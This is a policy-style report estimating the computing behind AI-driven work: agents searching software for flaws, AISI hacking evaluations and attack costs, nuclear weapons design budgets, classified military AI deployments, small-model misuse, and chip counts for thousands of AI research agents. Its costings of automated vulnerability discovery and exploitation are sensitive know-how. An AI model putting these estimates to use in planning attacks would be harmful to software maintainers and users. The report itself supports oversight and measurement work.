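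Following up an alarm may also cost much less than $20, because the agent knows where to start. Lu and Chen (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, gave four agents ten tasks from a benchmark of real flaws in open-source software and told them which entry point to attack in each program. Using the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, an agent called OpenCode crashed all ten programs for $8.58 in total. Cybench, another agent using the same model, crashed five for $49.34. The cost per success was $0.86 for OpenCode and $9.87 for Cybench, an elevenfold difference that came from the software around the model. Each agent tried each task only once, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but this is good evidence for Fort's view that the system matters a great deal.

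Lu and Chen also sorted the 777 million tokens used in 200 runs by purpose. Finding and understanding the relevant code took 43 per cent, and working out the flaw and how to trigger it took another 17 per cent. Better targeting should therefore save a lot. However, four existing methods for saving tokens reduced the cost without making the agents less successful in only about a quarter of comparisons. An interface Lu and Chen designed to stop agents rereading the same code reduced costs by 18 per cent for one agent and 24 per cent for another.

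Very narrow searches can cost even less. The tool in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) searches JavaScript packages for four kinds of flaw, at an average cost of 9 cents per package. Fort claims that AISLE's mixture of models searches well-defended code at a fraction of the cost of brute force, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026).

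Both sides of the dispute therefore attribute most of the cost to working out where to look. Anthropic paid for a thousand runs because it gave the model little more than a ranked list of files. A group with good targeting could probably find many of the easier flaws for much less, but it may still need one of the better models to find subtle ones like the OpenBSD flaw.

### How success changes with the token budget

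The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much it helps models to use more tokens. Most of its tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. These exercises test hacking skills in general, including finding flaws.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and the testing company Irregular raised the usual token limits considerably, in AISI's case to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the token limit increased the success rate by about the same amount. Around 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only between 10 million and 50 million tokens. An attempt at the full limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

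*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 71 such tasks, with five attempts at each. The models received feedback on whether they had succeeded, much as an agent does when it tests for a crash. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of ordinary programming, raising the token limit from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points.

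Many short attempts can be a better use of a token budget than one long one. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. A user could spend the same 50 million tokens on 25 short attempts, and if each had an independent 5 per cent chance, at least one would succeed 72 per cent of the time. But a task that takes 20 million tokens of work can't be completed in a short attempt, however many the model makes. A sensible search would start with short runs everywhere and continue the promising ones.

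Irregular suggests choosing the limit by cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost usually falls at first as the limit rises, because more attempts have time to finish. At higher limits it rises again, because models spend tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong.

The number of tokens a task needs grows roughly with the time it would take a skilled person. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. The best models could do tasks of about two hours with 80 per cent reliability when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of about 14 hours when given 50 million.

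AISI's longest exercises simulate attacks on whole networks. One has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A later version finished it in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI expected the first version to improve further with a larger budget, but McFadyen and colleagues found that the later version's performance levelled off before 100 million tokens. The simulated network has no active defenders, so attacking a real one could take more work or be beyond the model's ability.

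These budgets cost little. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* prices a run of 100 million tokens at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which got less far than the others. At $3 per chip-hour, $85 pays for one chip for a little over a day. A run of a billion tokens would cost $850 at the same rate, and a thousand of these larger runs would occupy 32 chips for a year.

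Larger budgets help less when a model can't check its own work. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tested models on business-logic flaws, which let a user do something the program should forbid. With the limits raised above 20 minutes and $5 per attempt, the models succeeded in eight of the 139 attempts they did not refuse. Five of those eight would have fitted within the old limits, and seven of the ten tasks remained unsolved.

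### Searching ten thousand code bases

A government might want to search all the software its country depends on. If each of 10,000 code bases took as much work as OpenBSD, the search would take 10 million runs and cost $200 million, which would buy 66.7 million chip-hours at $3 each.

| Time allowed | H100s in use | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 7,600 | 11 megawatts |
| 30 days | 93,000 | 135 megawatts |
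| One week | 397,000 | 577 megawatts |

As in the earlier examples, a lower hourly rate would raise these figures and a provider's margin would reduce them.

Few projects are as large as an operating system, so $20,000 is probably an overestimate for most of them. Good targeting would reduce the cost further. But one pass doesn't find every vulnerability, and programmers keep adding new code. A country that wanted to stay ahead would have to repeat the search, preferably each time a better model comes out.

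Even this campaign, if spread over a year, uses a modest amount of computing compared with what a large AI company has. It becomes a major operation only if someone wants the results within days. A defender might want them that quickly after learning that a rival had obtained a much better model, but it would then receive far more vulnerability reports than it could handle.

### Checking and fixing the flaws

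If each code base yielded 40 findings, roughly as many as OpenBSD did, the campaign would produce 400,000. At half a day per finding, reviewing them all would take 200,000 working days, or about 900 people for a year. At $200,000 per person, the review would cost about $180 million, nearly as much as the computing, and that excludes the cost of fixing anything.

Anthropic already has this problem on a smaller scale. It publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026), which can be compared with the totals Help Net Security reported for May.

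| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

The outside firms reviewed about 190 candidates a week between those dates. At that pace, they would need more than three years to review the 31,590 they had not reached by November, and about 40 years to review the 400,000 from the larger campaign. Maintainers fixed about 23 flaws a week, so they would need almost four years to work through the reports still waiting for a fix.

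These rates are approximate. The May figures cover only Mythos Preview, while the November ones include other Claude models. Anthropic also lowered some totals in November after finding many duplicates among the flaws it had reported (*About this dashboard*, 2026). Many of the unfixed reports are recent, so a low fix rate does not mean that maintainers ignore them.

Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can disclose vulnerabilities. It has bypassed the outside firms and sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unreviewed reports. This saves Anthropic time but leaves the maintainers to sort out any false alarms.

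Reviewers confirmed 94 per cent of the candidates they examined, but the others may still need review. Help Net Security reports that the software company Echo warned that the first 1,900 were probably not a random sample. If Anthropic sent the most promising candidates first, the rest could be considerably worse.

The models also misrate the severity of some flaws. Carlini and colleagues found that expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of an early sample of 198 reports. Later comparisons with independent scores and maintainers' own ratings were less favourable. Help Net Security reports that the model had rated eight of 27 published flaws as critical, and only one of those ratings held. Maintainers know how people install and use their software, which the source code often doesn't show. A team that repaired flaws in the model's order would therefore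 fix some less serious flaws before more serious ones.

Large companies can move faster on their own products because they employ the people who wrote them, while many open-source projects have no comparable staff. Anthropic reports that its partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software within a month. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

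Somebody else may find a flaw before it is reported. The security firm VulnCheck counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's records that developers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, and it worries that attackers will find others first.

Attackers need only one flaw that works on their target, and they can confirm it by testing the exploit, without reviewing and repairing thousands of others. A search the size of Anthropic's on OpenBSD, followed by ten attempts at an exploit at $2,000 each, would cost $40,000 in total. At $3 per chip-hour, that would occupy at most 80 chips for a week. A well-defended target might take several such searches, or they might all fail, as attempts to exploit the Linux kernel remotely did.

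## Weapons-relevant design

Weapon designers have no test that is both quick and conclusive, whereas an attacker can test an exploit by running it. A computer can simulate how a weapon design should behave, but eventually somebody has to build and test the hardware, which takes factories, laboratories and test ranges.

The best public evidence on what each step costs comes from the US nuclear weapons programme, because Congress has to approve its budget. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, designs, produces and maintains the country's warheads.

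### The design cycle

A design cycle consists of proposing, simulating, building and testing. Language models help mainly with proposing. They can search old reports, suggest changes, write the input files for a simulation and summarise its results. All of this is inference, which uses the same kind of chips as the searches for proofs and software flaws.

Simulation uses conventional supercomputers, and the programs that calculate the physics do not generate tokens. According to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, these programs combine mathematical descriptions of a weapon with experimental data, and specialists compare the results with real-world observations. Testing ranges from laboratory experiments to test flights.

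NNSA has requested $27.44 billion for weapons in the 2027 financial year. Some of its budget lines correspond roughly to the four steps.

| Step | Closest budget lines | Request | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing with AI | Secure AI computing equipment | $70 million | 0.3% |
| Simulating | Advanced Simulation and Computing | $910 million | 3.3% |
| Building | Production Modernization | $8.79 billion | 32% |
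| Testing | Assessment Science, Engineering, Inertial Confinement Fusion | $2.75 billion | 10% |

The match is approximate. For example, the simulation budget also pays for some AI work, and the testing lines include a good deal of analysis. Most of the remaining money goes on maintaining warheads, buildings and security. But the differences are large enough to remain after allowing for such problems. The planned increases follow the same pattern. Production would grow by 65 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), while the simulation budget would grow by 5 per cent.

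A fairer comparison leaves out the factories and uses only the $4.57 billion that NNSA requested for research and engineering. Simulation makes up 20 per cent of that request, and the $70 million for AI equipment makes up 1.5 per cent. If OpenAI's whole Navier–Stokes search cost $5 million, it cost roughly $6 per agent-hour. At that rate, running a thousand agents continuously for a year would cost $53 million, or just over 1 per cent of the research and engineering request.

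More agents would not much speed up the slowest steps, such as construction and physical testing. NNSA's new uranium processing plant will cost $10.35 billion, and the agency does not expect to complete it until January 2032. Simulation can help reject poor designs, but its accuracy depends on the experiments behind it. Even if agents produced a thousand promising designs, testing them would require the same limited laboratories and test flights.

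### When simulation needs its own machine

Making designs easier to propose can increase the demand for simulation. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, has built a system of agents called MADA that sets up and runs simulations of fusion experiments. Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design* reports that MADA typically ran tens of thousands of simulations on Tuolumne, then the world's twelfth-fastest supercomputer. Researchers previously spent days or weeks setting up such simulations by hand.

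Suppose an agent sets up 20,000 simulations that take one chip-hour each, and writes a million output tokens in the process. At $3 per chip-hour, the simulations cost $60,000. With Claude Opus 4.7, inference costs about $60, with $25 for output and the rest for the input the agent reads. Even if the agent read and wrote a hundred times as much, inference would cost $6,000, a tenth as much as simulation. Designers can train a fast approximate model on the results to replace some later simulations, but they have to run the first ones to get the training data.

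A large state programme might therefore need a dedicated supercomputer, especially if it runs many design campaigns at once. NNSA is working on seven warhead modernisation programmes at the same time, and it also runs very large searches. *Robust optimization of the ICF design on El Capitan*, a conference abstract, announced that El Capitan, the world's fastest supercomputer, would run an automated search over the summer of 2025 for the best design of one kind of fusion experiment. El Capitan cost $620 million, which would pay for more than 120 searches like the one for Navier–Stokes.

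NNSA's next large machine, Mission, has a budget of $250 million. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026) describes its three parts. Ranger uses ordinary processors for the most complex simulations, Sandstone uses Nvidia's Rubin chips for simulation and AI training, and Starlight uses Rubin chips mainly for inference. The laboratory scheduled Starlight for delivery in November 2026 and the other two for September 2027. It plans to begin regular classified work on Mission in March 2028.

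Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *FG-HPCC RFI Technical Considerations* (2025) asked companies about technology for a weapons computing centre in 2029 or 2030.

The objection is good, but it applies much more to simulation than to inference. It also makes weapons work harder to measure by counting AI chips, because the count would miss Ranger and could not distinguish simulation on Sandstone from AI training.

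### Isolated machines

Classified work cannot go to a commercial AI service. It runs on isolated machines, so it is not hidden among other customers' jobs and does not benefit from sharing chips with them.

The best-documented case is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed on 30 January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models there for the nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network later that year. In August, NNSA (2025) announced that OpenAI's models were running on it, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3.

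Venado has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with an AI chip of the H100's generation. If each draws 1,453 watts, Epoch AI's figure for an H100 with its share of the server and networking, together they would draw about 3.7 megawatts before cooling. Renting 2,560 H100s for a year at $3 an hour each would cost $67 million. A search like Anthropic's on OpenBSD, which needed at most 40 chips for a week, would use less than 2 per cent of Venado's chips for that time. Venado also does other work, including studies of how plutonium ages. NNSA did not say in its announcement how many of the chips run o3.

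Isolation makes small uses expensive for their size. Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights alone would need six of Venado's 96-gigabyte AI chips, and the cache would need more. An isolated project that set aside eight chips at $3 an hour each would pay about $210,000 a year, however many questions they answered. With ten users instead of several hundred, each token could cost dozens of times as much as on a commercial service. If the staff work 40 hours a week and nothing runs outside those hours, the chips sit idle about three-quarters of the time.

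For a government, $210,000 is still very little. Isolation adds a fixed minimum cost, but a project with a thousand busy agents would fill its own batches, so it would lose much less by not sharing.

The hardware can also be compact. Los Alamos National Laboratory expects each Rubin chip to deliver more than 12 times the AI performance of one of Venado's Hopper chips. At that ratio, about 213 Rubin chips, which would fit in three racks of 72, would match all of Venado. An existing laboratory could house them without a new building. An outsider might see the purchase in a budget, but couldn't learn from it what questions the staff asked.

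### The Pentagon's classified networks

The US military has since deployed AI much more widely, but it has disclosed less about the hardware. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the startup Reflection. Senator Warren's office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) dates the announcement to 1 May 2026. The companies will provide their technology at two security levels, Impact Levels 6 and 7. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 covers information up to secret and Level 7 covers more restricted data. If each level needs its own copy of a model, the minimum hardware needed doubles.

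Anthropic is not on the list. It wanted contract terms restricting the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of US citizens, and the department refused. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the military had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

The contracts give only a loose ceiling on computing. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. In July 2025 the department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If a company spent the full $200 million on H100 chips at $3 an hour each, it could run 7,600 of them for a year. The agreements also cover developing prototypes, so the real number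 is probably far lower.

Routine office use seems to need little computing, judging by usage figures from GenAI.mil, the military's unclassified AI platform. In its first five months, 1.3 million people sent it tens of millions of prompts. Fifty million prompts over 150 days would average about four a second. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, two or three GB200s running a model like Kimi K2.6 could handle that average load. Answers ten times as long would take about 21 chips, and peak hours would require several times more.

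Agents could raise these numbers considerably. The War Department reports that staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of them, but one official told Vincent in September that the platform still offered no way to build agents. The official could do four hours of government work in 20 minutes at home with a commercial model. The department may be counting tools much simpler than the agents that search for software flaws.

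Public evidence about computing footprints is limited. It includes Venado's chip count but not the number of tokens the weapons laboratories generate on it. The War Department's announcement does not specify the hardware for its classified networks, and Senator Warren's office complained that the department had not told Congress or the public how it uses the tools. None of these records identifies a weapon design that a language model improved.

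The records are also all American, so they give no basis for estimating how much computing China devotes to similar work. However, a Chinese programme on an isolated network would face the same disadvantages from not sharing chips.

### Small models and compute thresholds

Some harmful uses of AI don't need a supercomputer. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examines models with fewer than 30 billion weights, which can run on consumer hardware. It covers disinformation, fraud, voice cloning and similar digital campaigns but not weapon design, so it is stronger evidence about compute thresholds than about weapons.

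Puri collected the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six benchmarks and found that the model size needed for an average score of 35 per cent had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then broke historical campaigns into tasks, such as writing posts or generating images, and measured the computing each task needed on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. Finally, Puri ran simulations with a range of assumptions about the size of each campaign.

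A single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop chip could meet most of the estimates. Ten V100s exceeded the upper estimate for every campaign, and Puri found that such a system would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand. It would draw about 3 kilowatts, at about 300 watts per chip. The main uncertainty is whether models this small can carry out all the campaigns successfully, which Puri acknowledges nobody has fully proved.

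The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 training operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token. A model with 30 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 2.7 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the threshold. Many of the image and voice models in Puri's study are much smaller. The threshold applies to training, so it does not limit how much a model is used afterwards.

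A threshold low enough to catch the harmful campaigns would also catch a great deal of normal research and business. Puri measured five ordinary workloads, including protein structure prediction and spam detection, and found that each needed more computing than any of the campaigns.

Compute limits can still restrict uses whose harm grows with their size, such as mass surveillance, but a weapons project may need only one successful design. Puri suggests, without having measured it, that designing a pathogen with AI might take very little computing, and points out that anyone attempting it would still need a laboratory. Small models could therefore make a weapons project's computing almost impossible to detect without removing its physical needs. Puri recommends protecting the materials and data that such projects depend on, but expects this to be difficult because they are spread across many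 industries.

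## Running many AI agents as researchers

A company that uses agents to improve its models always has more tasks to give them, so the agents use chips for as long as the company wants research done. A search for a proof or a software flaw, by contrast, can stop at the first success, freeing its chips for other work.

### How research differs from a search

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a classification from Epoch AI to divide research into six phases: deciding what to study, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. In January, writing code for research and infrastructure took the largest share of the tokens OpenAI's researchers used. By August, they were using agents more in every phase, and notably more for technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning still took a tiny fraction of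 the tokens.

Some of these tasks have a checker. A test can confirm that code runs, and a benchmark can confirm that a new model scores higher than the old one. But no program can confirm that a research direction was worth a month of work. The tasks also depend on one another, since an agent can't analyse a training run that hasn't finished. The arithmetic of repeated attempts is therefore little help here. The amount of agent work depends on how many agents run, how fast and for how long:

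Tokens per day = agents running × tokens per second per agent × seconds each agent runs

A thousand agents each producing 50 tokens a second around the clock generate 4.3 billion tokens a day. Three thousand agents running at the same speed for eight hours generate the same number, but they need three times as many chips while they run. Neither arrangement guarantees a given amount of progress, because agents can use tokens on bad ideas or on work that another agent has already done.

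### What OpenAI's researchers use

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Both figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology companies, puts the median in late March at $14 a day, so it rose more than fortyfold in under five months.

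OpenAI also added up how long the agents ran and divided the total by eight hours, a standard working day. This gave 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. That is 24.8 hours, or on average about one agent running around the clock for every person at work. This level of use became normal quickly. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that in June the heaviest 1 per cent of users across the company ran agents for more than 60 hours a day. That is only about two and a half times the August average for research staff.

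These figures have several limits. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its data cover most, but not all, use of coding agents. As The Rundown AI points out, customer prices are not OpenAI's own costs, and running time does not measure useful research. An agent that watches a training run overnight adds many hours to the total but produces few tokens.

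People also still guide much of the work. In the six months before the report, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI describes its system as an automated research intern that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

### What Anthropic has measured

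Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September, proposes that AI companies measure how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how each company divides its computing. Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, reports that about 30,000 agents were active at once in August on Anthropic's most widely used internal platform.

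Claude also "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). On Anthropic's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. The share was below 1 per cent in February, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). By August AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

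To obtain these percentages, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. An outside evaluator might rate some tasks differently. The 26 per cent cannot be converted into a number of chips, because one task may need a hundred times as many tokens as another.

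Anthropic also examined its use of computing from 13 to 20 July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven work accounted for about 12 per cent of research computing that week, but this appears to be a misreading. Park and IT之家 both describe the 12 per cent as safety's share of the computing used for AI-led research. Their description also fits the purpose of the exercise, to show how much computing Anthropic gives to safety. Safety's share of all AI research computing was 6 per cent.

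The two percentages still set a rough upper limit on AI-led research. Suppose it used a fraction x of all research computing. Its safety work then used 0.12x, which can't be more than the 0.06 used by all safety work:

0.12x ≤ 0.06, so x ≤ 0.5

AI-led research therefore took at most about half of Anthropic's research computing that week, if Anthropic applied the same definitions to both percentages. This limit is loose because half of Anthropic's research computing is still a very large amount. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that research and development took most of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of the year.

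### From OpenAI's spending to chips

OpenAI's percentiles don't give a mean, but they do set a minimum for it. The top tenth of researchers each used at least $7,000 a day, and the next four-tenths each used at least $600. Even if everyone else used nothing, the mean would be:

0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940 per researcher per day

For an assumed 1,000 researchers, the total is $940,000 a day. At $3 per chip-hour, this pays for about 313,000 chip-hours, or 13,000 H100s running around the clock. They would draw 19 megawatts before cooling.

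| Assumptions | H100s in use | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 researchers, $940 each, $3 per chip-hour | 13,000 | 19 megawatts |
| The same, but half the price is OpenAI's margin | 6,500 | 9.5 megawatts |
| The same, but chips cost $1.50 an hour and there is no margin | 26,000 | 38 megawatts |
| The same as the first row, but with 3,000 researchers | 39,000 | 57 megawatts |
| The same as the first row, but with a mean of $3,800 | 52,000 | 76 megawatts |

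The $3,800 in the last row is an estimated mean that allows for people who use far more than $7,000 a day. The estimate is based on the assumption that the amounts follow a lognormal distribution, which means their logarithms form a bell curve. This is roughly true of many quantities with a few very large values. Fitting the distribution to OpenAI's two percentiles gives a spread σ of ln(7,000 ÷ 600) ÷ 1.28, or about 1.92, and a mean of $600 × e^(σ²/2), or about $3,800.

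That mean is probably too high. It implies that the top 1 per cent of researchers each use more than $50,000 a day. With 24.8 hours of agent work per researcher a day, it also implies a price of about $150 per agent-hour. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine research agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour. Even the minimum of $940 a day is about $38 per agent-hour, so OpenAI's researchers seem to use expensive models, fast responses or both.

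Counting tokens gives a somewhat lower estimate of the chips needed. Claude Opus 4.7 costs $60 per million output tokens with input included, so $940 a day buys each researcher about 16 million output tokens. A thousand researchers would then generate about 180,000 tokens a second. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for inputs of 25,000 tokens, about 100 GB200s running Kimi K2.6 could produce that many. If OpenAI's best models need ten to sixty times as much hardware, the total is 1,000 to 6,000 GB200s, which match the arithmetic speed of 2,500 to 15,000 H100s. The 13,000 H100s in the first row of the table are near the top of this range.

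These numbers are daily averages. If researchers did all their agent work in eight hours, the work in the first row would require 39,000 chips during the day and none at night. In practice, a company can use idle chips for training, and agents that work overnight spread the load.

### From 30,000 agents to chips

Anthropic's figure is a number of agents, so the conversion starts from the number of agents a chip can sustain. Artificial Analysis measured 57.5 agents per GB300 with the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro:

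30,000 agents ÷ 57.5 agents per chip = 522 chips

That is just over seven racks, which draw about 1.1 megawatts before cooling. But Anthropic's agents run Claude, and the most capable models need roughly ten to sixty times as much hardware per agent. This raises the estimate to between 5,200 and 31,000 GB300s, drawing 11 to 66 megawatts. They equal 13,000 to 79,000 H100s in arithmetic speed.

The model is the largest source of uncertainty, but the type of chip also matters. An H200 sustained only 1.4 agents in the same benchmark, so a company using H200s would need 21,000 of them even for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Longer histories, faster responses and any agents on Anthropic's other platforms would also increase the number of chips needed. Using smaller Claude models for routine tasks would reduce the number, as would time agents spend waiting for a test to finish or a person to reply, because they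 generate no tokens during that time.

Anthropic's monitoring data provide a check on how busy the agents are. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August, according to IT之家. If 30,000 agents were active throughout the month, each made about one decision every 80 seconds. That is slow for a coding agent, since the median output per turn in the sessions Artificial Analysis recorded was 150 tokens, which a model can write in a couple of seconds.

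At 150 tokens per decision, a billion decisions a month come to about 56,000 output tokens a second. By Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.6, 31 GB200s could produce that many, far fewer than the 522 GB300s above. The two methods would agree if the average decision took about 2,500 tokens, which is possible because models often reason before acting and a few long answers raise the mean well above the median. The 30,000 agents may also have been a peak, or many of them may have been open but waiting. In either case, the lower half of the range is more likely than the upper half.

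An estimate based on price is much higher. If every agent cost $22.50 an hour, like the nine research agents, 30,000 of them would cost $675,000 an hour. At $3 per chip-hour, this would pay for 225,000 H100s drawing 327 megawatts. But at one decision every 80 seconds, each decision would cost 50 cents, which would buy about 8,300 output tokens and their accompanying input at Claude Opus 4.7's prices. Few steps in a coding session need that many tokens. The nine agents probably did much more work per hour than the average agent on Anthropic's platform, and their costs may have included more than inference.

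Spending or tokens would be a better basis for comparing companies than the number of agents. If 1,000 OpenAI researchers each used 3.1 agent-workdays per workday, about 1,000 agents would be running on average, with 13 H100s per agent according to the spending estimate. The throughput estimate for Anthropic is equivalent to 0.4 to 2.6 H100s per agent. The companies may count waiting agents and agents started by other agents differently, and Anthropic's platform may serve many employees who aren't researchers.

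### How the AI 2027 forecast compares

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which a leading company automates its own research. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) calculated how much computing the company would need, and expected it to use 5 to 10 per cent of its computing to run AI researchers. Dean's detailed projection is slightly lower, rising from 1 per cent in 2024 to 4 per cent in 2026 and 6 per cent throughout 2027. Dean described this division of computing as a best guess, not an informed forecast.

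For early 2027, the 6 per cent came to 400,000 H100-equivalents running 300,000 copies of a model at 230 tokens a second each. Dean calculated the number of copies from the chip's memory capacity. The assumed model has 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 terabytes at half a byte each. The assumed chip, a large inference processor that the company designs itself, has 17.8 terabytes of memory. After the weights and a reserve, 11 terabytes remain for the cache, enough for 440 agents with histories of 20,000 tokens each.

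Each time the chip produces one token for every one of those agents, it reads all 16 terabytes of weights and cache. Its memory delivers 720 terabytes a second, so it can do this 45 times a second. A thousand such chips, equal to 100,000 H100s, would run 440,000 agents at 45 tokens a second each.

The company could also run fewer, faster copies. Dean estimated that the same thousand chips could run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each.

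| Arrangement | H100-equivalents | Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Total tokens per second per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many slow copies | 100,000 | 440,000 | 45 | 198 |
| Early 2027 forecast | 400,000 | 300,000 | 230 | 173 |
| Few very fast copies | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 13.5 |

In this model, making agents five times as fast reduces total output only slightly, but making them thirty times as fast cuts it by more than 90 per cent. The highest speeds make sense only for work that is holding up other tasks. Dean made these calculations for a chip that did not exist and did not fully model the delays in communication between chips. Even so, the forecast of 1.3 H100-equivalents per copy is in the middle of the 0.4 to 2.6 range for Anthropic's agents.

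Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at close to $40 billion a year. The shares below use that figure as the total. OpenAI's total is different, so its rows show only what share of a budget that size its agents would use. The throughput row uses an hourly cost of $2.30 per GB300, the cost of ownership that SemiAnalysis's figures imply.

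| Estimate | Cost per year | Share of $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 1,000 researchers at $940 a day | $340 million | 0.9% |
| OpenAI, 1,000 researchers at $3,800 a day | $1.4 billion | 3.5% |
| Anthropic, 30,000 agents from throughput | $105 million to $630 million | 0.3–1.6% |
| Anthropic, 30,000 agents at $22.50 an hour | $5.9 billion | 15% |
| Dean's projection for 2026 | $1.6 billion | 4% |
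| Dean's general range | $2 billion to $4 billion | 5–10% |

The best-supported estimates are below Dean's 4 per cent for 2026, but they are incomplete, because the OpenAI figure is a minimum and the Anthropic figure covers only one platform. Renting chips from a cloud company would cost more than owning them, but even doubling the hourly rate would raise the throughput estimate only to between 0.5 and 3.2 per cent. On this evidence, running the agents probably takes a few per cent of a leading company's computing at most. Dean's projection was roughly right, though perhaps a little high for 2026.

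Companies could replace these estimates with a direct measurement. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log the chip-hours used by every workload, with internal inference as a separate category. Anthropic calls computing "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

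### From 30,000 agents to 3 million

If the hardware needed per agent stays the same, the throughput estimate grows in proportion to the number of agents.

| Agents at once | GB300s | Power before cooling | Cost per year at $2.30 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 5,200 to 31,000 | 11 to 66 megawatts | $0.1 billion to $0.6 billion |
| 300,000 | 52,000 to 310,000 | 110 to 660 megawatts | $1.1 billion to $6.3 billion |
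| 3 million | 520,000 to 3.1 million | 1.1 to 6.6 gigawatts | $11 billion to $63 billion |

Running 300,000 agents, the number Dean forecasts for early 2027, would cost 3 to 16 per cent of a $40 billion computing budget. Dean's figure of 5 to 10 per cent falls within that range. Running 3 million would cost 26 to 158 per cent of the budget and, at the high end, need 3.1 million chips, nearly as many as all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025. That would be a very large operation for one company, but a small part of what the industry could support, since Li and Bye estimate that two years of the world's chip production could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents.

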